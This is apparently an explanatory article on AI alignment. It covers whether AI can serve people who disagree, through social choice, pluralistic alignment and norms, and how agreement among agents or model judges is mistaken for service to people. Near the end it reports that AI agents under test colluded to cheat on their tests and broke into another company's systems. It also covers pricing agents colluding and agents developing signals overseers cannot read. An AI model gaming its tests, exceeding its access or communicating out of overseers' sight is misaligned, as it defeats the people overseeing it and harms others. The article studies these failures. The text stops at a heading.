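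## If people disagree with each other, can an AI be aligned with them?

An AI can be aligned with one person even if other people disagree, because it only has to do what that person wants. Disagreement is an obstacle when an AI has to serve a group, since the members may not all want the same thing. The AI can still avoid what they all oppose or follow a procedure they all accept, but it usually can't do what each of them wants.

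### The argument from human disagreement

A common argument holds that humans aren't aligned with one another, so nobody can align AI with humans. Magnus Vinding made a version of it in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* (2018), which describes the problem as making powerful AI do what "we humans" want. Vinding argued that nobody could solve this precisely, even in principle, first because human values are "non-unique". His second reason, that nobody could build even one person's preferences into a machine, doesn't depend on people disagreeing.

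The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller was more cautious. He wrote in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) that if humans aren't aligned with each other, it will be "very hard" to align AI with "humans in general". In a 2024 blog post, *I Don't Understand AI Alignment*, Bastian Rieck called the current approach infeasible, mainly because "we are not aligned among each other". Powers (2026) suggests in *The AI Alignment Problem Is Really a Human Alignment Problem* that the greatest obstacle may be that humanity "has not yet learned how to align with itself".

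Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People want incompatible things.
2. An aligned AI does what people want.
3. Nothing can do incompatible things.
4. So no AI can be aligned with people.

When people's wishes conflict, an AI can't be aligned with everyone at once, but it can still be aligned in the sense of doing what its own principal wants. If a woman tells her robot to mow the lawn on Sunday morning and her neighbour wants quiet, the robot can do exactly what she wants. The neighbour may have a good complaint, but it is about her wishes, not about how faithfully the robot follows them.

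*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article on states' duty to regulate AI, shifts from alignment as an AI serving its principals to alignment as people agreeing with each other. It defines the alignment problem as making AI act on "our intended goals", whether those of developers, policymakers or others. One of its illustrations is Amelia Bedelia, a housekeeper in a children's book who is told to dust the furniture and covers it with dust. The article then concludes that the problem will be hard to solve "given that we cannot solve it even among ourselves", and explains that people must agree on their values before an AI can share them. That is a fair point about an AI meant to serve everyone, but it doesn't apply to Amelia's mistake, because nobody in her story disagreed about the furniture.

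Miller and Rieck avoid this mistake, since both object to value alignment with humanity as a whole. Miller's claim is about groups, and Rieck, who says "I do not mean to equivocate here", accepts that narrower goals such as limiting misinformation are more feasible.

Loose definitions make it easy to confuse the two targets. *Aligned with Whom?*, by the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, points out that several well-known definitions of alignment refer to what "we" want without saying who "we" are. In a January 2017 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, the writer describes asking AI researchers what they meant by "value-aligned AI". They typically answered "the user's values", although Russell had written about the values of the human race.

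*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), the most developed recent version of the argument, distinguishes three problems: a normative problem (deciding what the AI should be aligned with), an epistemic problem (finding out what people want and what actions will lead to) and a dynamic problem (the target changes over time). Only the normative problem comes from people disagreeing. A courier with a single dispatcher could still have the other two, because the dispatcher may give unclear instructions on Monday and have new priorities by Friday. Großmann also warns that an AI may change the preferences by which people later judge it, as the courier did by talking the dispatcher into Station Road.

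### How much disagreement is too much?

People have different priorities. Koenfucius (2026), in *Aligned, but with whom?*, cites a Gallup poll that asked Americans which values the country most needs. In it, 46% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats chose patriotism, while 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans chose equality. However, someone who leaves patriotism off a short list of urgent needs isn't necessarily against it, so the poll doesn't show that these groups want incompatible things from an AI.

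Miller acknowledges that most people in most cultures agree that murder is worse than assault, assault is worse than theft, and theft is worse than voluntary trade. One reader replied to Miller's post that some improvements to the world would please almost everyone, such as saving people who are dying of cancer. Another thought that alignment doesn't require perfect values, only that AI avoid horrible results such as human extinction. Miller answered that even longevity research divides people, and that plenty of groups, such as anti-natalists and eco-extremists, advocate human extinction.

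These examples show that no AI could satisfy everyone, a standard that no hospital or government meets either. They don't rule out a weaker standard, such as avoiding what nearly everyone opposes.

Some of Miller's readers thought a different problem was more urgent. One worried that AI would fail to serve anybody, even if its developers unfairly tried to make it serve a single person. This reader compared arguing about whose values to use to arguing about where a rocket should go when it might explode on the launch pad. Miller replied that people building rockets should argue about where they go, especially if most of humanity would be happy for them to land on its enemies. Both concerns are reasonable, because a group can't benefit from an AI that nobody can direct, and learning to direct one doesn't settle who should direct it.

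### When the principal is a group

One of Miller's examples is a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot can't always please all of them. To be faithful to the family, it needs a way to combine five people's wishes into one decision, and a majority vote is the obvious candidate.

But a majority vote may not produce a decision. Suppose that three housemates share a robot that has time for one job.

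| Housemate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cook | Clean | Garden |
| Ben | Clean | Garden | Cook |
| Cal | Garden | Cook | Clean |

Of three housemates, Ana and Cal would rather the robot cooked than cleaned, Ana and Ben would rather it cleaned than gardened, and Ben and Cal would rather it gardened than cooked. Each comparison has a 2–1 majority, but the majorities form a cycle, so whichever job the robot does, two of the three would have preferred the same other job.

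The robot could hold two votes, the first between two of the jobs and the second between the winner and the remaining job. But the job that enters last always wins. If the housemates first compare cooking with cleaning, cooking wins and then loses to gardening. If they start with cleaning and gardening, the robot ends up cooking. So a robot that chose the order of the votes could get any result it liked while obeying the majority every time.

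The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If three people rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle, or one in 18. On some questions, they cannot occur. Suppose that Ana wants the thermostat at 18 degrees, Ben at 20 and Cal at 22, and that each prefers settings closer to their own favourite. Then 20 beats each of the other settings by two votes to one, and the robot can act on a clear majority preference.

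Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1950. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that turns any possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for the group. We also want the rule to put one option above another whenever everybody does, and to compare two options using only how people rank those two. Only dictatorships meet these conditions, in which the group's ranking always follows one person's strict preferences.

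Relaxing any one of the conditions may avoid the problem. For example, the housemates could score the jobs from 0 to 10, so that strong preferences count for more than weak ones.

| Job | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 10 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Clean | 9 | 10 | 5 | 24 |
| Garden | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Cleaning wins easily. But Cal slightly prefers cooking, and can change the result by claiming to value cooking at 10 and cleaning at 0. The totals are then 20 for cooking and 19 for cleaning, so the robot cooks. It has followed the rule perfectly, but under that rule Cal benefited from giving it false information. We also have no obvious reason to think Ana's 10 reflects as strong a preference as Ben's.

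Another approach is not to require a complete ranking. All three housemates would presumably rather have the robot do any of the jobs than stand idle. This gives a *partial ordering*, which rules out standing idle but doesn't choose among the jobs. It is much less than a full set of instructions, but it shows that the group wants something.

### Serving users within limits

Korinek and Balwit build on partial orderings. An AI has *direct alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else, and *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. They want AI systems to have both.

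In two of their examples, a developer called Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarized. If Mark is dismayed by this, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If Mark finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants but failing at social alignment. The users may be equally polarized in both cases, but better instructions would help only in the first. In the second, somebody has to change Mark's incentives or options, for example by passing a law.

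Full social alignment would require society to have a complete ranking of all the choices an AI might face, and Arrow's theorem gives us reason to doubt that it has one. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that an AI not contradict the rankings people generally agree on, such as that saving lives is desirable. They accept near-universal agreement because requiring unanimity would leave too few rankings. Human rights similarly protect certain interests while leaving people free to disagree about the rest.

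This approach gives less guidance as groups grow, because larger groups tend to agree on less. It also leaves open what an AI should do where people disagree. People may still agree that the operator is free to choose, as when a company designs a new product. Where any choice will be controversial, Korinek and Balwit leave the decision to political institutions.

One of Miller's readers proposed something similar, an AI that obeys the relevant human authority unless that would violate human rights law. Another reader objected that people enforce this law so weakly that an AI following it rigidly would change how countries operate. That might be an improvement, but it would do more than preserve the limits people already live by.

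The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that aggregated human preferences are the wrong target, because some values produce failed states and extreme inequality. It proposes giving AI a fixed "floor" of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and letting it adapt to people's differing values only above that. The floor makes the AI's behaviour more predictable, but people can still disagree about it. Laws differ between countries and can be unjust, and even if the floor is good for people who reject it, they haven't chosen it. The paper acknowledges this and responds to objections about democratic legitimacy and cultural bias.

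### Different answers for different people

Limits on what an AI may do for one user don't determine which of its three users the housemates' robot should obey. *Pluralistic alignment* tries to represent people's differing values instead of combining them into a single target. LaCroix contrasts this with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, which aims at average preferences and obscures legitimate differences. If 60 of 100 people prefer blunt medical advice and 40 prefer gentle advice, a chatbot that gives everyone blunt advice won't suit the 40.

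Researchers have developed several alternatives. "Jury learning" models each evaluator separately, so that a minority's judgments aren't lost in an average. Other methods accept a range of viewpoints instead of looking for a single best one. In the medical example, the chatbot could ask each patient which style they prefer and suit all 100. LaCroix notes that companies have a reason not to do this, because consistent answers are easier to deliver at scale.

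Pluralism works best when one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else's. The 40 lose nothing when the 60 get blunt advice. But the housemates' robot can't cook, clean and garden in the same hour, so even a pluralistic robot that could explain all three points of view accurately would still have to choose which task to do.

### Agreeing on roles and procedures

People who disagree about an outcome may still agree on how someone in a particular role should behave. Two football teams both want to win, but they can agree on what makes a good referee. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these norms. Under this proposal, there would be many AI systems with different norms, instead of one that tried to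 satisfy humanity's combined preferences.

Tan and colleagues prefer norms for two main reasons. One is that combining preferences gives people an incentive to misreport them, as Cal did. The other is that a preference is not the same as a judgment about what is appropriate. Someone who enjoys rude jokes may still think that an office assistant shouldn't tell them. If developers ask that person only which joke is funnier, they will learn the wrong thing about how the assistant should behave.

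In Miller's household, the robot could follow the norms of a good domestic worker, which presumably include keeping the toddler safe and not sharing the teenager's messages with the parents without a good reason. These norms would settle some conflicts without a vote. They wouldn't settle whether the robot should cook or garden, and families disagree about how much privacy a teenager should have. The proposal still requires some agreement, though less than a shared ranking of outcomes would.

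Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling make a related proposal, which is to align AI with principles that come from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That can make the problem easier, since people who vote for rival candidates often agree on how to count the votes. But agreeing on a procedure is harder when everyone can see which outcome it will favour. The housemates know that the last job to enter the vote will win, so they would disagree about the order of the votes just as they disagreed about the jobs. They would have a better chance of agreeing on a procedure before they knew what the jobs were.

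LaCroix adds that other problems remain even when everyone accepts the procedure. Developers may translate the group's decision into a poor objective, and the group may be unable to check what the AI is doing. Powerful and well-informed participants may also have more influence than the rules give them.

### Looking for statements that many people endorse

AI can also help people find something to agree on. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. LaCroix describes it as an attempt to approximate structured democratic deliberation, in which people raise, debate and revise competing views. An AI of this kind looks for common ground and leaves people to decide whether to accept it, so it doesn't have to decide whose view is right.

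In the housemates' case, such a system might suggest that the robot cook on Monday, garden on Tuesday and clean on Wednesday. Each housemate would get their first, second and third choices once each. None of the votes could have produced this rota, because it wasn't among the options. All three might well accept it, and the robot would then have a clear instruction.

Wide endorsement isn't always useful. All three might also endorse the statement "The robot should use its time well", which gives the robot nothing to act on. If we scored statements by how many people endorse them, this one would score as highly as the rota. To judge such a system, we would need to know how specific its statements are, and whether people accept them after thinking about them or only because the wording hides their disagreement. Even a good statement doesn't ensure that the robot will act on it.

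### Relative principals

In LaCroix's account, any claim that an AI is aligned is relative to particular people. LaCroix describes misalignment along three axes: whether an AI's objective captures the true goal, whether people have the information they need to oversee the AI, and whose interests count. Improving one doesn't guarantee that the others improve. For example, an AI could be transparent and perform almost perfectly while serving one group at the expense of another.

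LaCroix divides the people involved into "shareholders", who create, deploy, regulate, use or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. The groups can overlap, but the most serious conflicts arise when they don't. For example, a predictive policing system that directs patrols may learn from arrest records, which partly reflect where officers patrolled in the past. It can then keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whose residents have the least opportunity to correct it.

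According to LaCroix, alignment gets harder as AI systems become more general, more widely used and relevant to more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had a narrow task and few people with conflicting aims for it. A general-purpose chatbot has a broad task and many people with conflicting aims. LaCroix presents this as a claim about the structure of the problem, not as a theorem. It fits the argument from disagreement well, because adding people to a group can reduce, but never increase, the number of choices that all of them endorse.

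This account answers the original argument by requiring "aligned with people" to specify which people. The robot lawnmower can be aligned with its owner and not with the neighbour without contradiction. But LaCroix also counts affected people as possible principals, which goes beyond the term's usual meaning in economics. The neighbour doesn't employ the robot, and the robot doesn't act on the neighbour's behalf. Treating the neighbour as a principal draws attention to a harm that direct alignment leaves out. But it also makes it harder to distinguish a robot that serves its owner badly from one that serves its owner well while harming someone else. Korinek and Balwit's two terms keep these cases separate.

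LaCroix concludes that talk of "solving" alignment is a category mistake, because institutions can only keep managing the conflicts. A reader of a similar post, *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, replied that an automated system generally good at managing and negotiating such conflicts could reasonably count as a solution. That would be a great achievement, but people might still reject its settlements, and being good at negotiating for people doesn't give a system the authority to bind them.

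### Can agreement and fidelity be separated completely?

An AI probably can't be aligned with a group whose members disagree until something determines what the group wants. If three owners of a delivery firm disagree about whether to deliver on Sundays and haven't voted, the firm has no wish about Sundays for its couriers to follow. A vote creates one, but only if the owners accept that votes settle such matters. Serving the firm faithfully therefore requires some agreement among its owners, at least about how to decide.

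One person's wishes can also conflict. *The self-unalignment problem* considers someone who wants to spend more attention on work but also cares about other things. An AI could raise the person's attention to work, at least for a while, by making them stop caring about the rest. It might do this because the person asked for it, even if it understood that they didn't really want it. To do better, it would have to weigh the person's conflicting wishes, much as the robot has to weigh the housemates'. A reader of the Duck of Minerva post pointed out that most people also care about the well-being of others, so an AI that ignored everyone else would displease its own user.

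Despite these links, agreement and fidelity are different. Suppose that Ana and Ben vote for the rota and Cal votes against it, wanting the robot to garden every day. If the housemates have agreed to follow majority decisions, a robot that cooks on Monday is faithful to the household, even though it isn't doing what Cal wants. Cal may accept the result because the vote was fair, but still want the robot to garden that day.

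Unanimity would narrow this gap but not always close it. If Cal voted for the rota too, Cal might sincerely want the robot to keep to it, and cooking on Monday would then serve that wish. But the vote would also be 3–0 if Cal had given in only because the other two wouldn't drop the subject.

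## When has agreement been measured and reported as service to people?

In many experiments, agreement or joint success among machines has been a poor guide to how well they served people. Most of the researchers measured both and reported the difference. Agreement is more likely to be mistaken for service when a single agreement figure is used in place of something nobody measured, as when a system acts as soon as its agents agree, or when a paper reports a percentage of matching verdicts as "alignment with humans".

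### Cooking with copies and with people

In *self-play*, an AI agent learns a game by playing with copies of itself. Agents trained this way have beaten experts at Go and other competitive games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues asked whether self-play would also produce good teammates for people.

They doubted it because a self-play agent expects its partner to play as well as it does. In their competitive example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, it expects 8 points and gets only 1 when its human partner makes a mistake.

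They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Some agents learned by self-play, and others practised with a program that imitated people. The researchers built this program from roughly half of the games they had recorded between people, about 16 in each of five kitchens.

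The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a second imitation of human play, built from the remaining recordings, they struggled to match an agent that merely copied people. The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one kind of agent. Agents that had practised with an imitation of human play beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two.

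Some of the self-play agents' habits explain the gap. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, so they waited for its soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen they played as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

The gap was smaller with real people than with a model imitating them, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people learned to work around the agents. If so, the score partly reflects people adapting to the agents, but it only counts soups, so it doesn't show which side adapted.

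*PopGen* (2026) breaks the failure down by task. It paired trained agents with unfamiliar partners that each did only part of the job, in a version of the game where a player also has to start the pot. The table gives averages per game.

| What the partner does | Self-play agent | Agent trained with varied partners |
|---|---|---|
| Fills pots and starts them, but never serves | Serves 5.55 soups | Serves 8.14 soups |
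| Fills pots only | Fetches 22.47 plates, serves nothing | Starts 0.78 pots, serves 0.72 soups |
| Fetches plates and serves, but never fetches onions | Fetches 0.05 plates and does nothing else | Starts 4.85 pots |

The self-play agent had learned to serve soup. When its partner did that too, nobody cooked.

Some of the trouble agents have with human partners may have little to do with teamwork. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when a person left plates on several counters, even in the simplest kitchen, trained agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down an onion. Agents that had trained with the human imitation had such problems too. The agents seem to have failed because the situation was new to them, which could also happen to an agent cooking alone.

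Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens. In support of this, a later team found that self-play across many kitchens can produce agents that cooperate well with people, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). But these agents still form habits of their own. Zhang and colleagues tested agents trained this way in a simple task where two agents must go to the same goal. With an unfamiliar partner and unfamiliar goal locations, they scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

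Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play Overcooked with six kinds of agent. The agent trained in varied kitchens with varied partners scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. None of the six was an ordinary self-play agent trained in a single kitchen, so the study doesn't show how far such an agent would now fall short with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested its agents with 40 people and also counted collisions per delivery. Like the ratings, that count measures part of the person's experience that the score can miss.

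*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports a possible exception to the pattern. AI coding agents wrote programs to play a newer version of the game. They were told to maximize only the score a program gets with a copy of itself, yet the paper describes them as zero-shot coordinators, meaning that they can coordinate with partners they haven't met. Perhaps a model trained on a great deal of human writing tends to choose obvious conventions. But the games in the paper's results tables paired programs with programs, so they don't show how people would fare.

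An agent may score well with a human partner without doing what that person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes more steps than onion soup, so agents trained to score points learn to make only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may want to cook with tomatoes, and in one example the agent spoils that person's plan. The agent is pursuing the team's score, which doesn't include its partner's preferences.

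None of these papers treats an agent's success with copies of itself as service to people. Carroll and colleagues called their results a "cautionary tale" about self-play for readers who might expect its success in competitive games to carry over to cooperation.

### Messages only the agents understand

Agents that work well together may communicate in ways that people can't follow. *Language drift* happens when agents gradually change how they use ordinary words because their training rewards only joint success. Carroll and colleagues mention a related case from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Agents that trained together learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to signal that the newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would immediately understand.

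Joint success can't detect the problem. Suppose two delivery robots have four words for four streets. There are 24 ways to match the words to the streets, and the robots will deliver every parcel correctly with any of them, provided they both use the same one. If they settle on one at random, a dispatcher who knows only the ordinary meanings will understand one word in four on average. The robots' success rate is 100% whichever matching they use, so the dispatcher can't use it to judge whether their messages mean what they appear to mean. Testing the robots with a human listener would show whether they do.

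The Hanabi agents' designers wanted agents that could play well with each other, and they succeeded. Carroll and colleagues cited the result as a warning about human partners, so the researchers weren't confusing coordination between agents with service to people. A high team score isn't evidence that people can supervise the agents by reading their messages.

### When a debate ends in agreement

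In *multi-agent debate*, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. Many such systems stop and act once the models agree. But agreement doesn't determine which answer the models settle on, just as the consensus equations didn't bring three agents to the value their operator wanted.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) recorded agreement and accuracy separately. Three different models debated for four rounds on exam questions with ten possible answers each. The percentages below follow from the paper's counts.

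| Subject | Questions | Ended in unanimous agreement | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 676 | 99% | 5% |
| Psychology | 399 | 98% | 17% |
| Engineering | 485 | 94% | 18% |
| Law | 551 | 92% | 32% |
| All eight subjects | 4,158 | 97% | 15% |

The models agreed almost equally often in mathematics and psychology, but their unanimous answers were wrong about three times as often in psychology, a difference no one could have detected from the agreement rates alone.

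The timing of agreement also mattered. The models ended with a unanimous wrong answer on 24% of the 1,963 questions on which they disagreed at first, but on only about 5% of the 2,195 on which they agreed from the start. The second group probably contained easier questions. Another likely reason is that models that agree before talking have reached the same answer separately, whereas models that agree after talking may have copied one another.

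Wang and colleagues write that "agreement is not evidence of correctness", which is too strong. The unanimous answers were right 85% of the time, and debate followed by a majority vote was more accurate than the other standard methods they tried. Their results do show that a system shouldn't treat every unanimous answer alike. They proposed using the models' stated probabilities to decide which answers to send to a person. In the final round, this method flagged 82% of the unanimous wrong answers and 32% of the unanimous right ones. Simple cut-offs based on the models' confidence caught almost as many errors.

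A debate between models can also look useful when each model would have done as well by thinking again on its own. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 4,900 exam questions. Usage is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
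| One copy answers | 75.13% | 700 |
| Five copies vote | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Five copies reconsider alone where they disagree, then vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Five copies debate where they disagree, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Compared with having the copies reconsider alone, debate corrected the group's vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. The vote was therefore no more accurate overall, even though individual copies' accuracy on disputed questions was higher after debate (46%) than after reconsidering alone (42%).

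Hao and colleagues also examined why the copies converged. On disputed questions, 37% of individual answers changed when a copy simply reconsidered. When copies whose answers hadn't changed saw what the others had chosen, they switched to another copy's answer in 29% of cases. All 960 of these switches brought an agent into agreement with at least one peer, but only 349 corrected its answer. Another 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

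Debate can spread a right answer that several agents already have, but it rarely produces one that none of them has. In one test, Hao and colleagues gave an agent four peers whose answers they controlled. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

The agents also need to be able to judge an argument. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) studied agents whose groups started with a wrong consensus on logic problems. Two stronger models corrected themselves in 34.4% and 30.0% of these cases, and a weaker one in 3.6%.

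Small models seem to gain little or nothing from unstructured debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten identical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Consensus rose as high as 90.1%, but debate was never more accurate than letting each model correct itself, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model debated whether answers were correct, and the group was slightly less accurate (87.04%) than one copy alone (87.81%). When the copies disagreed at first, one that was right changed its verdict to match the others 35–40% of the time.

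Exam accuracy is only a proxy for service, but someone who asks a factual question usually wants the right answer. These researchers carefully separated accuracy from agreement, but designers may confuse the two when they build systems that act on any unanimous answer, a rule that Wang and colleagues describe as common.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

Researchers often use one language model to mark another's answers, because paying people to do it is slow and expensive. The marks can depend on how similar the two models are. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For an early version of Claude judging its own answers, the difference was 25%. The data were too limited to show that the models favoured their own work, but using a different model as the judge is an obvious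 precaution.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this precaution may not be enough. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers knew each model's accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. They measured each model's similarity to the judge by how often the two chose the same option, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two wrong answers counted as agreement only if they were the same.

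In one example, a large Qwen model acting as judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order.

The pattern extended beyond models from the same family. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them more, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy. The adjusted correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is likely because a judge can't detect a mistake it would make itself. But Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish causation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable.

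Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If that continues, a panel of model judges will be less independent than it looks. They were correcting an assumption behind some public rankings that leaving the judge out of the ranking makes it fair.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 judges choose the better of two answers, and repeated the test with 16 of them to measure how consistent each judge was. One small judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency while repeatedly making the same error, a strong bias towards answers in one position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have had no such preference.

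Checking one model against another has a similar limitation. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model scored the "alignment" of other models' sentence completions from 0 to 10. To check that the scores were "meaningful and reproducible", the researchers had a second model from a different company score 100 of the completions. Choosing a different company was sensible. Close agreement would be good evidence that the scores are reproducible, but weaker evidence that they are meaningful, because both models could apply the same mistaken standard for a well-aligned answer.

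### "Alignment with humans" as a percentage

Papers about model judges often use "alignment" for the rate at which a judge's verdicts match people's. This rate can be high by chance. Suppose a person and a model each independently call 90% of answers "good" at random. They will both say "good" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both say "bad" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

A common correction is Cohen's kappa, the score that MAST's researchers used to check their annotators' agreement:

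kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If the two agreed on 91% of the answers, kappa would be 0.5, because 91% is halfway between chance agreement and full agreement. If each called only half of the answers "good", chance agreement would be 50%, and 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0.64.

A judge that called every answer "good" would have even higher uncorrected agreement with the person, at 90%, but its kappa would still be 0.

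Real results can be close to this example. *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how well models adapt to context and human values, reports that two of its model judges agreed on 90.8% of outcomes, with a kappa of only 0.453. These figures imply that the two judges would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, treat both kinds of figure as measures of "alignment". They had 13 judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, and corrected for chance agreement with Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa. The table compares some of these results with some from Norman and colleagues, who tested judges on pairs of answers where one was objectively better.

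| Comparison | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues: people and their own majority verdict | 98.5% | 0.96 |
| Thakur and colleagues: Llama-3 8B and people | Above 80% | 0.59 |
| Norman and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6 and the correct verdicts | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Norman and colleagues: GPT-4o and the correct verdicts | 66.7% | 0.31 |

Thakur and colleagues warn that a judge can agree with people on more than 90% of answers and still give a model an overall score that differs from theirs by more than 10 points. This happens when the judge's errors mostly go in one direction, for instance because it is too lenient.

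People who read only a paper's abstract can miss the chance rate of agreement even when the paper reports it. The abstract of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that strong judges such as GPT-4 reach "over 80% agreement" with people, but doesn't give the rate expected by chance. The body of the paper puts agreement at 85% without ties and 66% with them, and reports that random judges would agree 50% and 33% of the time. Applying the formula for kappa to these figures gives about 0.70 and 0.49. The paper's main claim still holds after this correction, because people agreed with one another slightly less, at 81% and 63%.

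Chance agreement can also explain less than a paper claims. Norman and colleagues found that judges who agreed about 85% of the time on the same test had a kappa of about 0.48, and attributed the gap to a chance agreement rate of about one third. But with that chance rate, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, since the 85% figure leaves out cases that people called a tie. The 2023 paper's figure of 66%, which includes ties, gives almost exactly the kappa that Norman and colleagues found.

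*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, comes closer to making the mistake itself. Its judge matched people's verdicts on 92.67% of 300 answers, which the paper says indicates "reliable alignment with human judgment". That could be right, but the percentage alone doesn't determine kappa, which would be 0.85 if the judge and the people each accepted half of the answers and 0.59 if they each accepted 90%. Readers could calculate kappa from the paper's table of matching and conflicting verdicts.

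Many judges still do well after the correction for chance agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 gave scores that correlated strongly with people's. Measured by kappa, 27 of those 36 also agreed with people at least about as well as people agreed with one another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies.

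A judge with a modest score can also be good enough for deciding which of two models is better. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, the small model Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of only 0.66, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did. It would still be a poor choice for deciding whether a particular answer was right.

Whichever measure researchers use, "alignment with humans" in these papers describes the judge, not the model being judged. A judge's ratings can match people's ratings on every answer even when half of the model's answers are wrong.

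## When have agents worked well together against the people they serve?

In the clearest documented case, from July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to cheat on their tests and broke into another company's systems. Pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high together, but unlike OpenAI's agents, they serve their principals, the firms that use them, and harm customers instead.

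### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the ways groups of agents fail into three kinds:

| Failure | Agents' goals | Is cooperation wanted? | Do the agents cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | No |
| Conflict | Different, but partly overlapping | Yes | No |
| Collusion | Competing | No | Yes |

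An experiment illustrates miscoordination between two language models that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Researchers had trained one model on American driving rules, which require pulling over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model did what it was trained to do, but their actions were incompatible.

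Conflict includes cases like the two farmers whose faithful pumps left them both worse off.

Of miscoordination, conflict and collusion, only collusion involves agents working well together. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to have less trouble with miscoordination, but they warn that capability could make conflict and collusion worse. They define collusion as cooperation in settings where "we" don't want it, such as markets. In a market, "we" presumably means customers and the public, since the sellers may want the collusion. Agents that collude may therefore still be serving their principals.

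### Programs that learn to keep prices high

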